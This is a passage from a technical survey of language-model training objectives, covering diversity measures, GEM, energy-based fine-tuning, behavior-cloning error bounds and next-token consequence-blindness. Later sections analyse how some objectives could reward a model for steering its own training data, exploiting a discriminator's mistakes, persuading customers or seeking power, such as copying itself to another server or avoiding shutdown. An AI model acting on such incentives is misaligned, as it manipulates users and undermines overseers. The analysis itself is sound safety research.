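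Token entropy, the average uncertainty of a model's next-token choices, can be a misleading measure of diversity. Suppose one model picks among 16 equally likely plots with its first token and then writes a fixed 99-token text for that plot. Its average entropy is 0.03 nats per token. Another model always tells the same plot but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at 50 of its 100 positions, which gives an average of 0.35. Most readers would call the first model more varied. The entropy of whole texts is also higher for the model with the synonyms.

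Damani and colleagues measure something closer to what readers notice, the average entropy of their labels for tone, pacing and other story features. This average treats each feature separately, so it wouldn't show if, for example, every sad story were also slow. More entropy isn't always better, so they also measure how far the distribution of labels is from that of human stories.

A more practical test is whether the variety is useful, for example whether at least one of 100 programs that a model writes for a problem passes the tests. Changing only the wording would not make a failing program pass. Wulfmeier and colleagues acknowledge that Self-BLEU and entropy provide little information about the effect on later training, such as whether a more varied model explores better in reinforcement learning.

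### More diverse than which baseline?

The reverse KL favors a few peaks of the data distribution, so one would expect it to reduce diversity. The reports of greater diversity don't necessarily contradict this, because they use different baselines and often different divergences.

Damani and colleagues' claim of more varied stories rests mainly on a comparison with RLVR. RLVR has no term for matching the distribution of human stories, so if one kind of story wins most often, nothing in the objective favors writing any other kind. Adding a discriminator restores variety that RLVR would have removed, but it can do this without producing more variety than SFT. Caccia and colleagues instead compared adversarial training with MLE and found that it reduced entropy, as the theory would suggest.

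Wulfmeier and colleagues report more diversity than with SFT, which is the harder claim to explain. But their offline loss comes from a χ² divergence with an entropy bonus and doesn't evaluate the model on its own text, so it isn't mode-seeking in the way the reverse KL is. SFT is also a less diverse baseline than the term "mass-covering" implies. If the data contain one answer to each prompt, the forward KL is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise describes SFT on small datasets as focusing the model on the few answers it has seen at the expense of other plausible ones. A method can therefore produce more diversity than SFT does by preserving more of what the model learned in pretraining, whatever the direction of its divergence.

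### GEM: more diversity from a token-level loss

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, do this with a small change to SFT. Their method, Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization (GEM), uses the loss

$$\sum_a q(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a^* \mid s), \qquad q(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)^{1/\beta},$$

where $a^*$ is the next token in the data. The second term is the MLE loss. The first lowers the probability of tokens in proportion to $q$, a sharper version of the model's own distribution, which training treats as fixed during each step. Li and colleagues describe $q$ as a second player in a game, like the discriminator in a GAN, but it needs no second network because it has a formula.

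Suppose the model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is correct. Before scaling by the learning rate, an MLE step raises the third logit by 0.8 and lowers the others by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. With $\beta = 0.7$, the value in the main experiments, a GEM step raises the third by 0.83 and lowers the others by 0.46, 0.31 and 0.06. GEM therefore lowers the most likely wrong token more than MLE does, and the least likely token less.

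Li and colleagues prove that with full knowledge of the data distribution $p$, GEM minimizes the reverse KL minus an entropy bonus:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) - \gamma H(\pi), \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{\beta} - 1.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight of the entropy bonus, not a discount factor. The solution is proportional to $p^{\beta}$. If the data contain two answers 90% and 10% of the time, the ideal GEM model gives them probabilities of about 82% and 18%. Without the bonus, minimizing the forward or reverse KL would give the same solution, so the extra diversity comes from the bonus, not from reversing the KL.

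The gradient of the GEM loss equals $\beta$ times the gradient of the MLE loss for a model run at temperature $\beta$, because $q$ is the distribution that the model would have at that temperature. With $\beta = 0.7$, GEM therefore amounts to training at temperature 0.7 and then sampling at temperature 1. Caccia and colleagues describe the same effect in the other direction, where a higher temperature during training leads to lower entropy afterward because the model adapts to it.

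If the model fit the data perfectly, training with MLE and sampling at a temperature of 1.43 would give the same result. In practice the results can differ, because fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and stops early. At temperature 0.7, the model is already more confident about the tokens it predicts well, so training tends to change those predictions less. This is consistent with the observation that GEM's parameters stayed closer to those of the pretrained model.

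The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with answers from several language models. The average entropy was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with MLE, and adding weight decay or noise to MLE hardly changed its entropy. Single answers were almost equally good with either method. The win rate in chat was 24.9% with GEM and 24.5% with MLE, and the pass rate in coding was 32.6% with GEM and 32.7% with MLE. GEM did better when the model could make several attempts. When a reward model picked the best of 32 chat answers, GEM's win rate was 3.1 points higher. With 100 attempts at each programming problem, the model trained with GEM solved 82.5% of the problems and the one trained with MLE solved 75.5%. On six general benchmarks, average performance fell by 0.3 points after fine-tuning with GEM and by 1.5 points with MLE.

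GEM evaluates one token at a time on prefixes from the dataset and has no look-ahead term. Training can therefore increase variety without making single answers worse, even when it does not treat text as a sequence of decisions. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that an ordinary entropy bonus sharply reduced MLE's accuracy on math, but this rules out only one way of adding entropy. GEM adds it differently and was not among their baselines. Comparing GEM directly with IQ-Learn over a range of temperatures would test how much of the diversity gain depends on looking ahead.

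### Matching features of generated text

Energy-Based Fine-Tuning (EBFT) also evaluates the model's own text but has no trained discriminator. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, its features, taken from layers at 25%, 50% and 75% of the network's depth. Training brings the average features of the model's continuations closer to those of the true continuations.

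For each prefix, the model writes $n$ continuations of eight tokens. Continuation $\hat y_j$ earns

$$r_j = 2\,\phi(\hat y_j) \cdot \Big(\phi(y) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \phi(\hat y_k)\Big),$$

where $\phi$ gives the features and $y$ is the true continuation. The first part rewards similarity to the true text, and the second penalizes similarity to the model's other attempts. To see why this matches a distribution, suppose that continuations are one token long and each possible token has its own feature. If the data contain "blue" and "gray" equally often and the model writes "blue" 90% of the time, "blue" earns −0.8 on average and "gray" earns 0.8. When the model writes each half of the time, both earn zero.

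EBFT's reward is a weighted sum of features, as in Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, but the features are a network's internal activations rather than hand-chosen. A formula gives the best weights, so no discriminator has to learn them. EBFT is therefore closely related to IRL, and its results are evidence about whether adversarial training is necessary.

Jelassi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on coding questions with reference solutions and, separately, on raw code. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B for translation. The table gives each method's best results without an SFT warm-up. COMET is a learned score for translation quality. The validation loss is the next-token loss on held-out text, where lower is better.

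| | Untrained | SFT | RLVR | EBFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding questions: most probable answer correct (%) | 48.4 | 48.3 | 53.5 | 54.8 |
| Coding questions: any of 16 answers correct (%) | 71.5 | 72.8 | 75.2 | 77.1 |
| Coding questions: validation loss | 0.338 | 0.289 | 0.774 | 0.207 |
| Raw code: most probable answer correct (%) | 47.3 | 50.4 | not possible | 54.8 |
| Raw code: any of 16 answers correct (%) | 70.2 | 74.7 | not possible | 76.9 |
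| Translation: COMET | 0.644 | 0.717 | 0.697 | 0.725 |
| Translation: validation loss | 1.870 | 1.782 | 2.454 | 1.670 |

EBFT, which used no program to check its answers, matched or beat RLVR in most comparisons. After an SFT warm-up, RLVR did better on some measures, including BLEU for translation, the reward it trained on.

The coding results don't show that EBFT increases diversity over SFT. Allowing 16 sampled answers instead of one raised the success rate by 27 points for SFT, 26 for EBFT and 24 for RLVR. EBFT therefore became more accurate with little loss of useful variety. RLVR lost somewhat more, so here too EBFT's diversity advantage is clearer over RLVR than over SFT.

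EBFT has a lower validation loss than SFT, which is surprising because SFT minimizes this loss directly on the training data. Jelassi and colleagues point out that their objective approximates a χ² divergence, which is nearly proportional to the KL when the model is close to the data. This explains why EBFT should lower the loss, but not why it should lower it more than SFT does. Part of the reason may be that EBFT used more computation. All methods trained for two epochs, but EBFT also generated and compared several continuations for each prefix. On the coding questions, SFT's validation loss was 0.301 after one epoch and 0.289 after two, so it was probably still improving when training ended.

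Replacing the feature network's pretrained weights with random ones reduced performance only modestly, and a larger feature network brought little improvement, so much of the gain doesn't seem to depend on a sophisticated judgment of meaning. Random features still depend on the whole text, so they can allow a crude comparison of the model's continuations with the true one. Training on the model's own text is therefore a plausible source of the gain, but it isn't sufficient with every loss, since iterative DPO also used the model's own answers and did much worse than RARO on reasoning tasks.

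EBFT also matched features better on continuations much longer than the eight-token ones it trained on, so better behavior over long texts may not require rewards computed over long continuations.

### When next-token training avoids errors that grow with length

The usual argument for IRL is that behavior cloning lets errors compound. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that under certain conditions cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the next-token loss, avoids this. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

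$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average total reward, $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from, and $R$ is the largest possible total reward for one sequence. The bound doesn't include the length of the sequence. If $R = 1$, there are 10,000 demonstrations and the logarithm equals 100, the gap is at most 0.08, whether the texts are 200 or 20,000 tokens long.

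The proof uses the probability that the two policies disagree at least once in a sequence. They write the same text until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whether it is measured on the demonstrator's texts or the learner's. A learner that rarely departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a demonstrated sequence will therefore also rarely depart when it writes on its own. A departure can lower the reward by at most $R$.

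This is compatible with the earlier calculation in which a 1% error rate per token spoils 87% of 200-token texts, because that calculation keeps the error rate fixed as texts get longer. But longer demonstrations provide more tokens to learn from. If a model uses the same parameters to predict every token, as language models do, training on the same number of longer texts can reduce the error per token enough to offset the extra chances for error.

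The older bound, which grows with the square of the length, doesn't capture this effect because it starts from an average error per step. If every token can earn a reward, $R$ grows with length, and the new bound grows in proportion to the length. Foster and colleagues also prove that in this case no method can do better in general, even if the demonstrator shows what to do in states the learner reaches.

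Human writing is less predictable than this. For less predictable demonstrators, the main term of the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the gap takes about four times as many demonstrations. This term still doesn't depend on length if the total reward is bounded. If rewards accumulate over tokens, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length, unless the model can recover from a single mistake with little loss of reward.

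The most doubtful assumption is that the learner can represent a policy that reproduces the demonstrator exactly. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by giving the demonstrator and the learner the same network architecture. Performance hardly depended on sequence length in a walking simulation and an Atari game. The results were less clear in a small language task, closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also require a more capable network.

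No current language model reproduces human writing exactly, and there is evidence that this matters. Jelassi and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Braverman and colleagues that the entropy of a model's next-token distribution rises as the model continues its own text. If the model matched its data perfectly, the entropy should stay about the same. Even with such a mismatch, Foster and colleagues can rule out error that grows with sequence length if the best available policy is close to the demonstrator over whole sequences. If it is close only on average per action, the error can grow.

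*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies this mismatch further. It finds that under next-token prediction, the error caused by an imperfect fit can grow in proportion to sequence length, and that efficient methods are unlikely to do much better in the worst case. It leaves open whether methods that can interact with the demonstrator could avoid this limit.

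IRL might still help in particular cases. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action is very hard to copy, but any mistake is easy to correct in the second step. A learner that can ask the demonstrator what to do in the states it reaches solves the task quickly, while cloning needs many examples. A learned reward might help in a similar way with text if it gave a high score to a good ending that the model reached by a different route from the demonstrator's. Foster and colleagues also mention earlier work in which IRL reduces the dependence on length when the transition rule is known, as it is when a language model writes alone. The case for IRL therefore depends on what the model can't copy and whether it can recover from its mistakes, and the length of the texts isn't enough to establish it.

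### How close the methods have come to pretraining

Nearly all the experiments with current language models begin after ordinary pretraining, and many add a further MLE warm-up. The largest model covered here that was trained this way is RAL's 32-billion-parameter generator. ScratchGAN, an early adversarial text model, used no MLE pretraining, but it did not clearly beat MLE.

Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that their offline method could eventually extend to pretraining data, but they don't test this. They caution that pretraining data represent preferred behavior less well than fine-tuning examples do, and suggest that the data could instead replace the model's own samples as a contrast to better demonstrations.

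Reinforcement Pre-Training, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2025, and two related methods called RLP and RLPT bring reinforcement learning closer to pretraining by rewarding reasoning or continuations that help predict ordinary text. According to Jelassi and colleagues, all three base their rewards on next-token likelihood or correct predictions of the pretraining text. They don't infer a reward from demonstrations or train a discriminator, so they don't test IRL at this stage.

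Training with EBFT on raw code comes closer to imitating pretraining data. The method starts from positions throughout a file and generates a short continuation from each in parallel, so it needs neither prompts nor tests. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes it as applicable to most training data. But this experiment used only 40,000 code samples and a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters. The paper recommends EBFT as a fine-tuning stage after next-token training, because each update is slower than in SFT.

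The gains seen in fine-tuning may also be smaller in pretraining. Li and colleagues expect MLE to reduce diversity less there, because the data are much larger and more varied, and Wulfmeier and colleagues saw larger gains in task performance on small datasets. Any advantage that comes from preventing a model from memorizing a few thousand answers would be smaller on a corpus of trillions of tokens.

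## Which consequences of its own output each objective rewards

Changing the training objective can affect both the quality of a model's text and whether training rewards the model for what its words lead to. Next-token training does not reward a model for this, but that is easy to misunderstand, because the model can still work out words before writing them, and its training does spread credit across a text.

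### Computing ahead

Predicting one word often depends on a later one. To choose between "a" and "an" after "For dessert she ate", a good predictor has to estimate whether "pear" or "apple" will follow. Rhymes may take more preparation. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," a model could write the next line word by word and look for a rhyme at the end, or choose "rabbit" early and write toward it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes work by Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, planned ahead for both "rabbit" and "habit".

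It is less clear how common this is in open models. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a simple classifier could read the coming rhyme from the model's internal activity at the end of the first line, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. In the other models, replacing that activity had almost no effect on the rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that amplifying the internal features for a different rhyme changed the rhyme in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. These results may differ partly because the interventions differ. A model can respond to a feature that a researcher amplifies without using that feature in ordinary writing.

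This kind of planning fits next-token training. Poets choose their words with the rhyme in mind, so a model that predicts the rhyme can better predict the words before it.

### Credit across positions

Next-token training also rewards some computation that is useless for the next token. At each position, a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) computes internal values that later positions can read. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the model's parameters as used at position $i$, the gradient of the total loss is

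$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j .$$

The terms with $j > i$ adjust the computation at one position so that it helps predictions at later ones. A model with limited capacity may therefore predict the next token slightly less accurately in order to predict harder tokens better later.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured this in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* by training models with the cross-position terms removed. In one synthetic task, the model sometimes had to add up a sine function of the ten preceding inputs, which is much easier if it computes each sine in advance. Ordinary models had errors of 0.003 to 0.096, compared with 0.97 to 1.26 for models trained without those terms. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26.

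The effect on real text was much smaller. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 without the cross-position terms. A model that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Most of what later positions use therefore seems to be a by-product of predicting the next token. In another test, a frozen copy of the ordinary model supplied the earlier computations, so the new model had to predict only the next token. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that preparing for later tokens raised the ordinary model's loss by only about 0.02. Wu and colleagues found that the cross-position terms mattered more in larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters they tested.

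### Consequence-blindness

These gradients reward useful computation, but they don't reward choosing a token for its effect on the text, because teacher forcing always supplies the true prefix.

Suppose a token follows some phrase 1% of the time in the training data, and a long string of identical symbols always comes after that token. A model that wrote the token more often would produce very predictable text. But raising the token's probability from 1% to 50% would increase the average loss at that position from 0.06 to 0.69. It would not reduce any later loss, because the string would still appear after only 1% of the phrase's occurrences in the training data. Next-token training therefore gives a model no incentive to make its own text predictable.

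Whether such a model is shortsighted or farsighted depends on what those words mean. It can represent later words, and its training rewards preparation for later predictions but does not reward or penalize the consequences of its output. Only this last property depends on whether the data are independent of the model's output.

Consequence-blindness is a property of the training and doesn't restrict what the model learns to write. Human text is full of people persuading, bargaining and planning, and a model that imitates them writes words that would serve their aims, although training never rewarded it for achieving those aims.

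### When the data include the model's own text

The argument fails if the model's output affects its training data, as can happen when a developer fine-tunes a model on its own answers. Training on a random sample of the model's current output has no effect on average, because answers appear in the sample about as often as the model already produces them. But if raters discard the bad answers, SFT on the rest moves the model in the same average direction as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for each accepted answer and 0 for each rejected one. An early token then becomes more likely if it tends to lead to an accepted answer, so a procedure that looks like ordinary supervised learning can reward consequences.

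A model can also influence training data more indirectly, when people publish and share some of its output on the web and a later model trains on it. This changes the later model's training data, not the first model's own. Whether a series of such training runs would favor models that influence their successors' data depends on how developers produce each new model from the previous ones.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

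*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides terms for this problem. An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner would adopt the behavior more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training. It is pursued if the learner adopts the behavior. An incentive can be present but hidden because the learning algorithm never connects the behavior with its later benefit.

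They tested this with two very simple tasks, so that if a learner didn't pursue a revealed incentive, lack of ability would be an unlikely reason. In the supervised task, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best honest prediction for each is 0. But if its prediction for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step, so a bad prediction now makes a later one easy.

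Ordinary gradient descent did not learn this trick. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often adopted the trick. The loss function had not changed, but the selection process favored learners that happened to make their own task easier.

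The reinforcement learning task is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step, but it lowers the reward at the next step by 1. With a discount factor of 0, only the current reward counts, so the learner should defect. A plain policy gradient method did defect, but learners with population-based training often cooperated.

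A discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee that a learner ignores its effects on the future. Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action, had this discount factor and no selection process, but it also failed in three of five runs, cooperating about 80–90% of the time. The learner tends to repeat its moves, so each move usually follows an identical one. Its estimates therefore give cooperation some of the credit that belongs to the previous move.

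Next-token training on fixed human text gives a model no incentive to influence its data. The incentive can exist if a company trains a series of models on text that its earlier models helped write, since a model that made the web more predictable would lower its successors' losses. Gradient descent on each fixed dataset would still not reward a model for this influence, but a developer who ran many such series and kept copying the most successful models could select for it. Choosing the best of 16 checkpoints is much weaker selection, equivalent to only four yes-or-no choices.

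### Attempts to test for steering

It is hard to tell from a language model's behavior whether it chooses words for their later effects. In an informal experiment in 2022, researchers tested four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, on more than 1,000 prompts. Each prompt gave two options labelled A and B, one harmless and the other toxic or false, and asked the model to choose between them with equal probability. The researchers measured only the probability of the next token, "A" or "B". Three of the four models favored the letter of the harmless option noticeably more than the original GPT-3 models did.

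The letters are neutral, so the models might have been avoiding what they would have to write afterward. But the toxic text was already in the prompt next to its letter, so a model could avoid that letter by association, without regard for later tokens. The researchers also learned that OpenAI had trained most of these models by SFT on human-written examples and top-rated model answers, not by reinforcement learning as they had assumed. This kind of training can still reward consequences, as the argument about accepted answers shows.

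A sharper test would compare prompts after which the model is likely to repeat its chosen option in full with prompts after which it need only give a letter. Stronger avoidance in the first case would suggest that the later text affects the choice. But a pure next-token predictor could also produce this result. If a prompt describes a conversation in which an AI never says anything offensive, the predictor would avoid openings that usually lead to offensive text, because such openings are rare in conversations that fit the description.

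Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma has a similar problem when applied to a language model, because the model may cooperate only because people in its training data do. A convincing test has to separate the effect of the objective from the effect of imitating people who plan ahead, so it helps to work out what each objective would reward.

### The two gradients

Next-token training and on-policy imitation change the model in the following directions:

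$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{next-token training:} \quad & \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}} \sum_i \nabla \log \pi(x_i \mid x_{<i}), \\
\text{on-policy imitation:} \quad & \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi} \sum_i \Big( \sum_{j \ge i} \gamma^{\,j-i} r_j \Big) \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid y_{<i}).
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$, and $r_j$ is the discriminator's reward for token $j$, held fixed during the update. In next-token training, each token in the data has a weight of 1, and its prefix is text a person wrote. In on-policy imitation, the model generates both the token and its prefix, and the token's weight is the discounted sum of rewards from that token to the end of the text. If the discriminator scores only finished answers, every token receives credit for the final score.

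How much reward follows a token depends partly on the demonstrations and partly on what the model is able to write next.

### An example with two openings

Suppose demonstrators start half of their answers with A and half with B, and each opening has one correct continuation. The model always continues A correctly but continues B correctly only 20% of the time, and it can't improve at B, perhaps because it is too small. How often should it start with A?

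MLE trains the model to open with B 50% of the time, because half of the training texts do and the loss for the opening depends only on how often the demonstrators used each opening. Continuing B poorly adds to the loss, but the model can't reduce that part by choosing B less often, because its choices don't change the training texts.

GAIL's objective gives a different answer. Let $p$ be the probability that the model chooses A, and suppose that an ideal discriminator scores whole answers. The entropy bonus is zero. The formula for the best discriminator then gives these rewards, $-\log(1-D)$:

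| Model's choice of A | Reward for A | B with correct continuation | B with wrong continuation | Average reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.79 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 77% | 0.50 | 2.49 | 0 | 0.50 |

At 50%, A earns more than B on average, so training makes A more likely. As the model overuses A, the discriminator increasingly associates A with the model and its reward falls. Correct answers that start with B become rarer in the model's output, so their reward rises. The two openings earn the same when

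$$\log \frac{p}{0.5+p} = 0.2 \,\log \frac{0.2(1-p)}{0.5+0.2(1-p)},$$

which gives $p \approx 0.77$. The model chooses A more often than the demonstrators do because it is better at finishing what A starts.

If the model continues B correctly 50% of the time, it settles on choosing A 59% of the time. If it continues B correctly 80% of the time, it chooses A 52% of the time, and if it continues B perfectly, this returns to 50%. Near perfect imitation, each percentage point of error in continuing B shifts the choice by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The added incentive is therefore to steer toward text that the model imitates well, and it disappears as imitation becomes exact.

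A real model can usually get better at continuing B, and the same rewards encourage this, since a correct continuation gets a reward of 2.49 and a wrong one gets 0. But steering away from B slows this learning, because only 23% of the model's answers now start with B. With next-token training, the model would practice the continuation of B in half of the texts.

### What changes the size of the effect

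The 77% figure applies to a discriminator that scores whole answers. In Ho and Ermon's original version, the discriminator scores each token, so it also penalizes overuse of A at the opening. For two-token answers, the model settles at about 60%. If nine tokens follow the opening and all of them depend on whether the first continuation token was right, it settles at about 73%. The result approaches 77% as the affected text gets longer.

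The choice of divergence matters more. Under the reverse KL, which GAD approximates with an ideal discriminator, the best probability of an opening $o$ is

$$\pi(o) \propto p_{\text{demo}}(o)\, e^{-K(o)},$$

where $K(o)$ is the reverse KL divergence between the model's continuations of $o$ and the demonstrators'. The formula follows from splitting the divergence into a part for the opening and a part for what comes after it. Under the forward KL, the average over continuations uses the demonstrators' frequencies of the openings, so the best choice is just $p_{\text{demo}}(o)$.

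Suppose the demonstrators make the model's mistake in 1% of their continuations of B. (If they never made it, the reverse KL would be infinite for any model that ever chose B.) $K(B)$ is then 3.19, and the model chooses A 96% of the time, compared with 76% under GAIL's whole-answer objective. A preference for text that the model imitates well is thus another form of the reverse KL's mode-seeking behavior. It could have contributed to the drop in entropy that Caccia and colleagues saw when adversarial training began, although an imperfect discriminator could cause the same drop.

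To test for steering in a model trained by adversarial imitation, a researcher could measure how often the model uses each opening compared with the demonstrators, and how well it continues that opening when someone else supplies it. If the objective causes steering, the model should overuse the openings it continues best. The same model trained by MLE on the same data would serve as a control.

Even when imitation is exact, other parts of a training method can still favor some outputs over others. An entropy bonus rewards a token for the variety of text that can follow it. With a weight of 0.1, an opening with 100 equally likely continuations receives 0.46 more reward than an opening with one. If rewards stop at the end of the text, GAIL's positive reward for each token also favors longer answers, even when $D$ is 1/2 everywhere.

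### What each method lets a model influence

The methods differ in which text the training objective scores, and therefore in what a token can change to the model's advantage:

| Objective | Text that enters the objective | What the model could gain by influencing |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token training | Demonstrations | Nothing |
| Offline IQ-Learn | Demonstrations | Nothing |
| SequenceMatch | Demonstrations and the model's samples | How closely the rest of its text matches the demonstrations |
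| Discriminator on whole answers | Demonstrations and the model's answers | The final score of the answer |
| Discriminator blind to reasoning | The same, without the reasoning | The final score, with free choice of reasoning |
| On-policy imitation by an agent | Actions and the environment's responses | The later state of the environment |

Offline IQ-Learn's objective takes account of later tokens, but not of the consequences of the model's own output. Wulfmeier and colleagues write that IRL methods "take into account the impact on future tokens", but in the offline version those tokens come from the demonstrator, so the model's choices cannot change them.

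In the example with two openings, the look-ahead term pushes the other way, toward B. With answers of two tokens, $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the best probability of A is about 46%. The penalty favors giving the two demonstrated answers the same total probability, so it raises the probability of B to compensate for the model giving B's correct continuation too little. The IQ-Learn derivation showed that the offline loss has the same solution as matching the policy's own text, but only if the model is flexible enough. When the model can't continue B well, the offline loss favors B, while matching the policy's own text favors A.

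SequenceMatch is not consequence-blind, because its loss includes text the model has written and its squared penalty gives each token credit for what can follow it. But the reward depends only on how closely the text resembles the demonstrations, and the model can influence it only by adding or deleting tokens in the current text.

SequenceMatch also contains a hidden incentive in Krueger and colleagues' sense. The average penalty would fall if the model wrote more text on which its scores are already consistent from one position to the next. But Cundy and Ermon take the sampled texts from a buffer of earlier outputs and treat them as fixed when they compute the gradient. The update therefore improves the scores on those texts without directly rewarding the model for writing them. Selecting among many training runs by this loss could reveal the incentive.

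A discriminator that scores whole answers, as in GAD, rewards any choice that raises the final score, whether the choice improves the imitation, steers toward easy material or exploits the discriminator's mistakes. The reward does not account for anything that happens after the answer ends.

The answer also affects later training, because the developer uses it to retrain the discriminator. For example, a student might gain in the long run by making an obvious mistake now, because the discriminator would learn to look for that mistake and might become worse at detecting others. The policy update hides this incentive because it credits each answer only for its own score under the current discriminator. As with SequenceMatch, selection among many runs could reveal it.

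RARO and RAL hide the reasoning from the discriminator, so training rewards any reasoning that leads to a higher-scoring answer. In the example, the model could use its reasoning to work out which opening it can continue convincingly. A penalty for moving away from the reference model limits this planning but doesn't prevent it. These methods give the model more room to plan for a high score from the discriminator than methods that imitate every token.

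### Agents that change their environment

A model can influence more when its actions affect users, files or other programs. Next-token training on a log of such actions still ignores the consequences of the model's own output, because the log already contains the responses to those actions. On-policy imitation lets the model act and then credits each action with the rewards that follow.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated an environment made up of users, in which a news recommender predicted which article each user would click. Showing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users with little interest in the articles they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only at accuracies above 60%, so weaker recommenders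 did not seem to benefit from the incentive. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, to keep them from benefiting from their own earlier influence, had largely solved the problem in the two simple tasks but did not work well here.

On-policy imitation needs no such outer selection, because its gradient already credits actions for their later effects. Suppose a company trains a sales agent on conversations in which 60% of customers renewed a contract, and the discriminator sees the whole conversation, including the customer's decision. The objective then rewards the agent for persuading customers as often as the demonstrators did. If 50% of the agent's customers renew, the log odds that a conversation is a demonstration, judged by the outcome alone, are 0.18 for a renewal and −0.22 for a refusal, so training rewards the agent for persuading more customers. If 80% renew, the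 log odds are −0.29 for a renewal and 0.69 for a refusal, so training rewards the agent for persuading fewer.

If the discriminator sees only the agent's own messages, the customer's decision isn't part of the score. The agent could still gain by steering customers toward replies that it can answer as a human would. This is like the example with two openings, but the continuation now depends partly on another person.

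RLVR and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model of human ratings supplies the reward, use the same kind of gradient but with a different reward and no target frequency. A verifier that accepts only correct answers gives A an average reward of 1 and B 0.2, so the best policy always chooses A. It would still always choose A if the model continued B correctly 80% of the time, whereas the best policy under GAIL's objective would choose A only 52% of the time. A penalty for moving away from a reference model weakens the preference for A but, with a typical small weight, doesn't remove it. Similarly, an agent with a fixed reward for each renewal would gain from every additional customer it persuaded, while the imitating agent would gain only until it reached 60%.

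## Whether these objectives would favor power-seeking

An agent seeks power when it gathers resources, keeps its options open or avoids shutdown because doing so helps with many goals. A fixed reward can favor this, since an agent with more resources can usually collect more reward. Imitation instead rewards a model for doing things as often as its demonstrators do. How well this protects against power-seeking depends on how closely the model matches the demonstrators and on what it does in situations they never faced.

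### A limit that holds for any training method

A good imitator won't deliberately do things that its demonstrators wouldn't do, whereas a model trained to maximize a reward may find creative and harmful ways to earn it. The total variation distance turns this into a precise limit. If $P$ is the distribution of whole sequences when the model acts and $Q$ is the distribution when the demonstrators act, the distance is

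$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_E |P(E) - Q(E)| = \tfrac12 \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|,$$

where $E$ can be any event, such as "the agent copies itself to another server". The sequences include the replies of users and programs, so an event can also be a consequence, such as the agent obtaining a password. If the distance is $\epsilon$, no event is more than $\epsilon$ likelier under the model than under the demonstrators, whatever method the developer used. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, something that demonstrators do in one case in a million would happen in at most about 1% of the model's cases.

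A useful limit requires the model to match the demonstrator very closely. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between them is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where the KL divergence can be taken in either direction. Guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 with this bound requires a KL divergence of at most 0.0002 nats for the whole sequence, or an average of 0.0000002 per token for a text of 1,000 tokens. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that the forward KL of behavior cloning over whole sequences shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, if the learner can represent a smoothed version of the demonstrator. Halving the guaranteed distance then takes about four times as many demonstrations.

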